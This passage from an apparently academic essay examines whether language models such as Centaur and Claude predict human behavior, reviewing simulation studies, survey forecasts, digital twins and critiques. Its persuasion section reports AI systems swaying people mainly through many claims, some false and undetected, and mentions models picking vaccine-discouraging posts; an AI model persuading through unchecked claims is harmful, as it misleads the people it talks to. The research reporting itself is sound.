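Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They fitted each specialized model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input included everything the participant had done so far in the session, so it could adapt to someone who kept choosing the safe option. This probably also explains why Centaur did substantially better than the noise ceiling, the best score that people's inconsistency should allow, in the two experiments where Binz and colleagues estimated one. They too attribute the result to the context available to the model.

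The lower rows of the table cover experiments not in Psych-101. One used a familiar two-step game but changed the story from spaceships looking for treasure to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option gambling task. The researchers gave each specialized model the parameters it had learned from the most similar experiment in the collection. With three options, the transferred model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. They had no specialized model to transfer to the logic questions because nothing in the collection was similar. Centaur also did well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

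Centaur's most impressive feature is its range, since each formula covers only one kind of task. Much of that range probably comes from Llama's original training on ordinary text. A much smaller Llama model, fine-tuned the same way, did well on experiments close to the training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning Llama for other purposes, such as following instructions, made it no better at predicting people. The unfamiliar experiments were still psychology experiments with instructions and a short list of responses. Other researchers have asked whether Centaur's accuracy holds when the instructions change.

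Binz and colleagues also had Centaur simulate participants through whole experiments, feeding its own choices back into it. In one gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, and people earned 52.8. In a game where participants had to predict another player's moves, it was right 64 percent of the time when the other player was human and 35 percent when the player was an artificial agent. The human participants had shown the same pattern. Because Centaur was simulating them, a good imitation had to include their trouble with artificial players, so its lower accuracy there doesn't show that it can understand only minds like ours.

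For a narrow task, people can write down a theory that predicts choices about as well as a large network. In one of the experiments, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the choices and proposed that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than earlier theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product a better expert favored even though it had fewer positive ratings overall. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better). Heal's doubts concern open-ended thinking, and nobody has used Centaur to find a formula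 for that.

The paper *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behavior "sans cognition" because it proposes no mechanisms. This is a serious objection to using Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it does not count against using Centaur to test whether a predictor needs human cognitive mechanisms. That test requires that Centaur lack those mechanisms, which only evidence about its internal workings could show.

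### Forecasting experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' average answers to a question. The difference is the treatment effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans for their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They prompted GPT-4, then a leading model, to answer as various Americans would after seeing each message, and calculated predicted effects from its average answers in the same way. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

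The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. They also correlated highly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted by the time its training data ended, so memory of the results can't be the main explanation for its accuracy. It may still have read about many similar studies, as human forecasters have.

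GPT-4 was much worse at estimating how large the effects were. Its estimates were about twice the real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher who wrote a commentary on the study. A researcher could therefore use it to choose the more promising of two messages, but not to judge whether either was worth sending. Combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, which suggests that people and the model make somewhat different mistakes. In a separate set of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the real effects, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

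Fine-tuning also helps models predict people's responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained small models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the best of these models matched the spread of people's answers in unseen studies about 13 percent better than GPT-4o, a much larger model.

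Newer general-purpose models need less of this help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a model specialized for European surveys, small enough to run on a laptop, with Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which received a few example answers in the prompt. When two groups of Europeans differed on an opinion question, the specialized model got the direction of the difference right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for Opus 5, 80.9 percent for Opus 5.5, and 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographic facts.

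The general-purpose models were clearly better on new questions. Turning Opus 5.5's predicted distribution of answers into the real one would require moving about 3.3 percent of respondents to a different answer, compared with 4.7 percent for the specialized model.

### How to score a prediction about one person

If a woman says in March that most people can be trusted and in April that they can't, no single prediction can match both answers. Researchers therefore often compare a model's accuracy with people's own consistency, which they measure by asking the same questions twice. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers and the model matches 68 percent, its normalized score is 68 divided by 80, or 0.85.

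In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported a normalized score of 85 percent for simulations of 1,052 Americans. Journalists and companies have sometimes described such simulations as copies of people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the figure is easy to misread as a raw rate of agreement, and that simulations given only demographic facts about each person scored about 70 percent.

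A normalized score can also be high for a predictor that knows nothing about the individual, since many questions have an answer that most people give. And a person's own consistency isn't really an upper limit. Suppose a man asked whether he is happy says yes nine times out of ten, depending on his mood. His answers on two occasions will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A program that always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time, for a normalized score of 1.10, but this doesn't show that it understands him better than he understands himself. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they came from for a similar reason.

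### Simulating people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An automated interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their childhood, family, work and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered everything again.

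The researchers put what they knew about a participant into a prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it survey questions whose answers they had withheld. They also removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The right-hand column of the table shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis for predicting the survey answers | Answers matched | Normalized |
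|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned smaller model, same personal data | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

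Claude with demographic facts did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. If 0.75 is the score for ignoring the individual, then 0.92 closes about two thirds of the gap between that and the participants' own consistency. That is a real achievement, but "92 percent accurate" makes it sound much larger. The interview alone now gives 0.87, close to the 0.85 of 2024, so two years of better language models seem to have added little, although the questions may differ between the two versions.

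The decision trees are a modern relative of the formulas Meehl defended. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no splits that a computer fits to data. Like recommender software, the trees need other people's answers to the question they are predicting. Claude matched their accuracy without any such answers, presumably because it has a lot of general information about people, though some of that information probably came from published discussions of the same survey.

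Park and colleagues found that Claude could get an answer from an interview in two ways. For about one question in ten, the participant had more or less stated the answer while talking about something else. For about four in ten, the interview gave a basis for inferring it. For instance, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no workplace supervisor. No one had to tell Claude in advance that being a student was relevant to having a boss. Ruth's friend makes the same kind of inference when he works out what follows from a canceled ferry.

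The way participants expressed themselves added little to the prediction of their survey answers, though it may be informative in other ways. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries reduced accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent, and deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript reduced it to 67.1 percent. The model seems to rely on a modest number of facts about each person.

### Where the simulations fail

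The games gave a different result. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys didn't improve Claude's predictions of these choices. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 when it had only demographic facts and 0.28 for a predictor that gave everyone the average choice. More accurate predictions were possible, because participants' own two attempts differed by only 0.21 on average.

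Claude's simulated players came closer than real people to the choice that would earn the most money. This is roughly the error Goldman had in mind when he objected to Dennett that people don't treat each other as ideally rational. A smaller model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' choices was instead too generous, and it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews show what people say they value, but not how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake. A friend who had seen someone split a restaurant bill might predict better, but nobody tested this.

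Other studies call such simulations digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a dataset in which 2,058 Americans each answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. Twins built from it matched about 72 percent of individual answers, or 0.88 after normalization. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports large-scale tests in which the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was only 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

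These results are largely compatible. Suppose nine people in ten say they would return a lost wallet. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone matches 90 percent of the answers but can't identify the tenth person. A correlation across people measures only how well the predictions tell them apart, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. The results for 2026 are better. When Claude had only demographic facts, its answers matched those of a Claude with no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and matched the person's own 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the uninformed model's 64 percent of the time and the person's 73 percent. The predictions now mainly reflected the individual, but this required hours of the person's own testimony.

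### Averages are easier than individuals

Language models predict group averages better than they predict individuals. Claude did about as well as GPT-4 had at forecasting treatment effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran on their participants, Claude's forecasts using interview and survey data correlated with the results at 0.92. Five experiments is a small number, but it makes sense that averages are easier to predict. One person may skip a wedding because of a quarrel that nobody else knows about. Across a thousand people in the same situation, such private reasons mostly cancel out, so the average depends mainly on the circumstances they share.

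Claude's simulated people varied 70 percent as much as real ones when given only demographic facts, and 87 percent as much when given interviews and surveys. Their attitudes also matched their ideology too closely, so a simulated conservative held fewer opinions that one wouldn't expect of a conservative than a real one did. The average correlation between ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among the simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.38 among those based on interviews and surveys.

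The simulations also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 when based on demographic facts and 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys. This is partly because the standard measure of an effect divides the difference between groups by the variation within them, so simulated people who are too much alike make any effect look larger. In one experiment, the treatment had no detectable effect on the participants, but the simulations based on demographic facts responded to it, while those based on interviews did not.

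A current language model could usefully predict how most people will react to a canceled ferry. To predict what a particular person will do, it needs a lot of information about that person, and its prediction deserves less trust if the decision involves money.

### Persuading people without knowing them

One might conclude that a system understands people if it can reliably change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

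The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems, which included Claude and GPT models, raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They became slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

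Speed and length seem to explain the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, this advantage disappeared. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the different kinds of persuader, human and AI. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

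Someone could make many claims without knowing much about the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive, but one explanation they suggest is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. If so, making many claims compensates for not knowing which one would work. Paying attention to the listener didn't help the human persuaders much either. Those who reported relying on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuading people from reasoning about their minds.

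Some evidence points the other way. At human speed, the AI systems still did as well as the coached debaters, who are presumably good at sensing what a listener will accept. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did, although the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for that charity. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. But people can feel understood by a system that doesn't understand them, and Claude was instructed to use the same strategy with everyone, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

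The effects of the policy conversations also faded. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A persuader can briefly change someone's answer without learning much about what that person cares about.

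Predicting which message will work before anyone has read it is better evidence of knowledge about people. Bickley describes how the study of GPT-4's forecasts tested whether the model could pick out the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. He warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among existing ones. Choosing well would take knowledge of how readers respond on average, but a propagandist wouldn't need to predict what any one reader will do.

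## Predictions about new and altered situations

Most accuracy figures for Centaur and simulated survey respondents come from held-out tests. A good score on such a test shows that a model can generalize beyond its training examples. It shows much less about how the model would do on a novel-situation test, in which the task, the wording or an intervention differs in kind from anything in training.

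### When the rules change

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's ferry has five years of booking records. A clerk notices that people who book a month ahead nearly always turn up, and he writes a formula to predict how full each Friday's ferry will be. He fits the formula to four of the years, and it predicts the fifth well. Then the company opens a route to another island, and he tries the formula there. This is a harder test because the people on that island may travel for different reasons.

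The manager asks what would happen if tickets became refundable. The formula predicts no change, since early bookers turn up. But they turn up because they would otherwise lose their money. With refundable tickets, people will book early just in case, and the ferry may leave half empty. The clerk could not have found this mistake by checking the old records, because every ticket in them was nonrefundable.

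The manager's question is counterfactual, meaning it is about what people would do if something were different. The formula can predict an ordinary Friday as long as the old pattern continues, but to predict the effect of a change, it would have to reflect why the pattern exists. Counterfactual predictions are also harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer until someone makes the change.

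In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models governments used to plan economic policy couldn't be relied on to judge a new policy, because they were fitted to patterns under an old one. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. For example, unemployment in many countries tended to be low when inflation was high. This may have been partly because firms mistook a general rise in prices for growing demand for their own goods, and so hired more people. The pattern made it look as if a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But if a government keeps inflation high on purpose, firms come to expect it and stop making the mistake, so the pattern disappears.

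### What a shared mind should add

Ruth's neighbor has never seen a refundable ferry ticket either, but he can ask himself what he would do if he could get his money back, and he sees at once that he would book early. On Goldman's account, it doesn't matter that nobody has faced the situation before, as long as his mind and starting point are relevantly like those of the people whose behavior he is predicting. Simulationists should therefore expect shared machinery to carry over to new cases where learned patterns fail. This is probably the best reason to think that predicting behavior requires something like a human mind.

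A mathematical result seems to support the view that predicting people in new situations requires human-like machinery. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, cite a proof by Iris van Rooij and others that no feasible method can take observations of people and find a model that responds as they do to every possible input. Every language model must therefore respond differently from people to some inputs. People who simulate others don't need to find such a model, because they were born with one. But the proof doesn't show which inputs a model will fail on or how common they are, and a predictor that failed only on very strange ones would still be useful.

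Lucas's argument doesn't favor simulation over theory either. Economists who accepted it wrote models of what firms and households want and expect, and worked out from these how behavior would change under a new policy, without imagining themselves in the same position. Such a model is a theory of the process behind the behavior, and it can also cover cases that nobody has seen. How well it does so depends on whether the theory is right.

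### Theory as a substitute for data

Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues organized choice prediction competitions about choices between gambles. Entrants received people's choices in one set of problems and submitted programs to predict choices in problems the entrants had not seen.

The organizers of the 2015 competition offered their own model, BEAST. It assumes that people compare the average payoffs of the two options, with some error, and also imagine a few possible outcomes of each. People imagine some of these outcomes according to the stated probabilities. For others, they treat all outcomes as equally likely, assume the worst, or consider only whether they win or lose. A variant of BEAST won, and programs that relied on machine learning alone did worse. Plonsky and colleagues then used the ideas in BEAST as inputs to a standard learning program, and the combination predicted better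 than the winner. A similar combination won the next competition, in 2018.

In 2019 David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and colleagues combined the two in another way. They trained a neural network on a large number of choices generated by a psychological model, then continued training it on the small set of real human choices. The network beat the previous best results on data from both competitions. They explained that human choices are so noisy that a network trained only on them needs an enormous number, and that training on the psychological model's choices first reduced the number needed.

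With enough data, a network needs less help from psychological theory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a later study in which Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 gambling problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, and it learned prospect theory's curve for the value of gains and losses without being given it. Plonsky and colleagues have since reported that adding BEAST improves predictions even with large datasets, and that the combined model predicts well in experimental settings it was not trained on.

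These results suggest that general knowledge about how people choose can carry over to new problems even when the predictor has no human-like machinery. They are weaker evidence about really new situations, since the organizers drew the test problems from the same space of gambles as the training problems. Psychologists could also base their theories on decades of research on gambling, and no model like BEAST exists for situations such as weddings.

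### Removing the task from the prompt

Critics of Centaur changed or removed parts of its input text. If the model predicts people's behavior by understanding what they are doing, its accuracy should drop sharply without a description of the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, gave Centaur a participant's past choices without the psychological task, and it still beat the specialized models. In other tests, they removed the past choices, and it did worse than the specialized models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, and that it may be insensitive to the task itself.

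Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the records of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that followed this order would have predicted people very badly, but Centaur again beat the specialized models on all four. It did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the missing information. Even so, Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't understand instructions.

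The test with the false instruction to press J every time seems to prove less than claimed, because the input still included the real participant's choices, and he had not always pressed J. Someone predicting his choices would notice after a few of them that he was ignoring the instruction, and would ignore it too. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes a related point by imagining a demon that compares Centaur's task across all 160 experiments and finds it identical each time. Centaur reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues. It is never a participant itself, so an instruction to the participant is part of the story, not an order to Centaur.

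Oh and Gobet ran a more thorough version of these tests. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, and for the eight most comparable ones they removed different parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. They then measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. In a task with two options, for example, guessing scores 0.69, and lower scores are better. If a model scores 0.44 with the full prompt and 0.48 without the instructions, it keeps 0.21 of its 0.25 advantage, or 84 percent.

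| What the prompt contained | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The original layout, with vague words such as "some points" or "a shape" in place of what the participant saw and was told | −12% |
| A list of the possible responses and the participant's past choices | −26% |

A negative number means the model did worse than guessing, which happens when it makes confident mistakes. So past choices alone were not enough on average, although they were enough for the two experiments of this sort that Xie and Zhu had used. Removing the instructions did little harm, presumably because a few rounds of a game usually make its rules clear. The vague prompts were also unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the sharp drop in performance.

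Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the sets are unrelated, so a good predictor should ignore their order. In another, the experimenters adjust each offer of money to the person's previous answer, so the order matters. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in the first experiment but changed them substantially in the second. This is hard to explain if the models only extend a sequence of key presses, but it doesn't show that they would predict behavior well in a new experiment.

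### New experiments

Oh and Gobet tested that separately, using 18 experiments from a newer collection that their models had not been trained on. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models scored nearly the same, between 0.51 and 0.54. On the new experiments they ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger models did clearly better. The raw scores from the two sets are not comparable, because some experiments are harder to predict than others, but each set also allows a comparison with the best model not trained on human choices. All 14 models that had been trained on human choices beat that model in familiar experiments, but only three did in new ones.

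Training on psychology experiments therefore seems to have taught the small models a lot about those experiments but much less about people in general. More participants of the same kind would not help much, since each doubling of the data improved the scores less than the one before. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider variety of experiments would help more, but they did not test this.

Centaur, which is much larger, did better. Marcel Binz, who led its development, pointed to its success when a familiar game was given a different story, and told The New York Times (2025) that "there is quite a bit of generalization happening". *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the Llama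 model it came from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This real but modest improvement is the closest Centaur's developers have come to answering the charge that it only exploits shortcuts.

The same work suggests that better chatbots may not be better predictors of people. Companies first train a language model to continue text and then train it further to be a helpful and correct assistant. Models with only the first kind of training have predicted human choices better with each generation, but the second kind made predictions worse in nearly every comparison, and the loss has grown. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The loss was largest for reasoning problems and questions about language. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, which a model picks up from their writing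 and then loses when it learns to give correct answers.

They also tried telling the models facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education. This made almost no difference to predictions of individual choices, even in experiments on how behavior changes as children grow up. The participant's earlier choices may already have revealed whatever age would have added, but a model that knew how eight-year-olds differ from adults should still have predicted the first few choices better when told the participant's age. Another 2026 test, *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues), found that general-purpose models still understate how much people differ, while models trained on behavior often do worse at predicting individuals.

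### Reading computer programs

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur further from its training data in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They collected nine earlier studies in which programmers read short pieces of code and then said what the code would print, rated how readable it was, or looked for errors. They turned the studies into text and compared Centaur's predictions with Llama's.

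Centaur's average score was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85, which means that Centaur gave the participant's response a probability of roughly 20 percent and Llama gave it roughly 16 percent. Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies. Both models did very badly, with scores above 4, when participants had to write longer answers, because an exact match is then much harder to predict.

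Lehmen and colleagues also removed parts of the text. Without the participant's earlier answers, Centaur's lead over Llama more than doubled. Without the code or the task description, its lead shrank. So Llama depended more on the participant's earlier answers, and Centaur made more use of what the participant was looking at. A model that had learned only a shortcut would be expected to do the opposite. With all of this removed, Centaur's lead was larger still, apparently because it had been trained to predict single-character answers. Part of its advantage is therefore only familiarity with the format of experiments.

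The one study in which Llama did slightly better concerned "atoms of confusion", small patterns in code that appear to do one thing but do another. Two other studies dealt with such patterns, and in all three Llama made better use of the code than Centaur did. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that these patterns may confuse people in a way that Centaur's training data didn't cover. A simulationist might say that human readers have an advantage here, because misreading the code themselves shows them that it is easy to misread. But Lehmen and colleagues didn't have people predict the programmers' answers, so their study can't show whether people would have done better than Centaur.

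### Predicting without a person to follow

In all these tests, the model's input includes what the participant has done so far. That information isn't available when predicting the results of an experiment nobody has run. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this matters with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until, without warning, they swap. A very simple model could predict that a player will repeat her last choice. It would be right on most rounds, because players usually stick with a machine that pays. It would be wrong mainly when she switches, and it would recover on the next round by copying her. But if it had to play the game itself, it would never switch in response to the payouts.

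They had Centaur play three games by itself:

- In the game with the swap, one machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and they swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of others better than Llama did but adapted less to the swap when it played. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The "players" it had to match were simulated by a simple learning formula, so this game doesn't compare it with real people.
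- In the second game, players first tried the machines as instructed and then had either one free choice or six. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, since they can use what they learn. Centaur's play didn't show this difference, although the game was in its training data.
- In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, players have to work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one. A specialized model did better at predicting people and at playing.

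This is a serious limitation for anyone testing an experiment on Centaur before running it on people. Small errors build up because the model predicts each choice from a record that includes its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like play in the games they tried, so the result seems to vary with the game and perhaps with the setup.

*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. They could also get it to report reaction times of one millisecond. A person who predicts others by simulating them shares their limits, so he can try to remember the digits and notice that he has forgotten them. The comparison isn't quite fair to Centaur,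 though, because, as *Not Even Wrong* points out, Binz and colleagues never gave people the written versions of the experiments that the model receives. A person with the list of digits in front of her could also copy out all 256.

### One word changed

Schröder and colleagues tested whether language models respond to small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 of these scenarios, sometimes by changing a single letter. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and told them that odd words were not mistakes. They gave four language models the same instructions.

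| Scenario, with the new wording in brackets | People, old and new | GPT-4o-mini, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame [shave] him | −2.9, 0.5 | −3.9, −3.8 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its owner [key] | 3.4, −0.5 | 3.6, 3.7 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully [rightfully] convicted prisoners | 2.6, −1.4 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats [rats] | −2.8, 1.2 | −4.0, −1.6 |

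With the original wording, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. With the new wording, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Centaur. The change in wording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.2 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4 and Centaur's by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues explain that language models treat similar strings of words alike, even when a small change gives a sentence a quite different meaning. They mention a similar failure on false-belief tests, in which models overlooked details such as a container being transparent.

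It is a good experiment because the first results looked almost perfect and gave no sign of the problem. But some of the new scenarios are deliberately absurd, and people disagreed more about them than about the old ones. Llama and Centaur reacted somewhat to the new meanings, and by one measure their reactions were not significantly weaker than people's after a correction for multiple tests. All four models were available by 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since. The result shows how a model can match people on familiar examples without having learned what the examples were about, but it can't establish that the models of 2026 still make these mistakes.

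Centaur's ratings were very close to Llama's, so its training on ten million human choices seems to have made no difference here. That training included tasks such as slot machine games, which provide no information about shaving an elder.

### Delphi

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model built to predict moral judgments. They trained it on about 1.7 million examples of how people judge everyday situations and reported that it agreed with people about 92 percent of the time on examples kept out of training. It could also handle some combinations of circumstances that were unlikely to be in its training data. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong.

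The public soon found cases where Delphi failed. Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist, asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and Delphi answered that he should. When he asked about saving 101 others, it answered that he should not. Anyone who accepted the first trade would accept the second, because the extra life is obviously a reason in favor, so Delphi had evidently learned many judgments without learning how reasons add up. Other users found that Delphi would approve of terrible acts if they added that the acts would make everyone happy.

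Schröder and colleagues report that a later version of Delphi did substantially better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and adjusted its judgments to fine details of context. Its developers acknowledged that it had picked up the biases and cultural limits of the people who supplied the examples, and recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly. Plonsky and colleagues did something similar with gambles. This combination might help with cases like Austerweil's, though people agree much less about moral theories than about whether it is all right to shave someone.

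### People in unfamiliar situations

People also often fail to predict behavior in situations they have never been in, though simulationists would expect them to do well. In the best-known example, Stanley Milgram described his obedience experiments to a group of psychiatrists before they knew the results. The experimenter told each subject to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. The psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to continue to the highest level, but nearly two thirds did in the standard version.

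The psychiatrists had human minds and professional experience with other people's, but they were not standing in the laboratory with the experimenter insisting that they go on. Imagining that pressure was apparently not enough. A simulation theorist can again blame the inputs to the simulation. That may be right, but then shared machinery helps in a new situation only if the predictor can also imagine the situation accurately, which is harder the newer the situation is.

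People often make smaller mistakes of this kind. In 2008 the psychologists Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake asked students to guess how many strangers they would need to approach to get a set of questionnaires filled in, then sent them out to do it. The students guessed about twice as many as it took. Flynn and Lake suggested that people who ask for help think about how much trouble helping will be for the other person, and overlook how awkward it is to refuse. Ruth may well decide not to ask the neighbor for his boat because she is sure he will say no.

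These failures differ from the models'. Hardly anyone would misjudge the elder who got a shave, because people understand the sentence before they judge the act. People go wrong when a situation puts someone under pressure that is hard to imagine. A language model might do better at Milgram's question than the psychiatrists did, but only because it has read about the answer, so the question wouldn't test whether it can predict behavior in a new situation.

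A fair comparison would give people and models the same new situation, collect both sets of predictions, and check them against what happens. The unpublished survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues used come closest, but their participants only read a message and answered a question, which is a familiar task. Comparisons using more unusual situations would show how far a model's predictions generalize, but not whether the model relies on stored patterns or on something more like a person's own way of deciding.

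## What happens inside a language model that predicts people

Engineers didn't design language models to work like brains. A model such as Claude passes text through a fixed series of layers, and its parameters don't change while people use it. But it learned from text that people wrote. If it correctly predicts that Ruth will ask her neighbor about his boat, a theory-theorist can say that information about people was enough. A simulation theorist can say that training produced something like a human mind because that was the best way to predict what people write. Accurate predictions fit both explanations, so researchers have to examine how the model makes them.

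### Three ways to reach the same prediction

The model could have reached its prediction about Ruth in at least three ways:

- It may have learned a theory of people. It would then hold information about what Ruth believes and wants, and about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and work out her next step from that.
- It may have acquired processes like a person's. It would then deal with the canceled ferry much as it would if it had to reach the mainland itself, and attribute the result to Ruth.
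- It may rely on surface patterns in text. Stories about canceled ferries often go on to mention boats, and the model may have picked up this association without representing Ruth as someone with a problem.

A model that relies on surface patterns should make wrong predictions when someone changes a word that affects the meaning, as several models did when Schröder and colleagues changed "shame" to "shave". If a model has a theory, it should contain an internal representation of Ruth's belief that the ferry isn't running, and altering that representation should change the prediction as if her belief had changed. If it uses processes like a person's, the parts that produce its own choices should also help predict Ruth's, and it should probably share some human weaknesses, such as forgetting.

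These possibilities can overlap. A model may do different things on different tasks, and Stich and Nichols count any stored information about psychology as a theory, even a plain list. The most important question for Heal's argument is whether the information is organized well enough to cover a situation nobody has written about.

### Whose belief is it?

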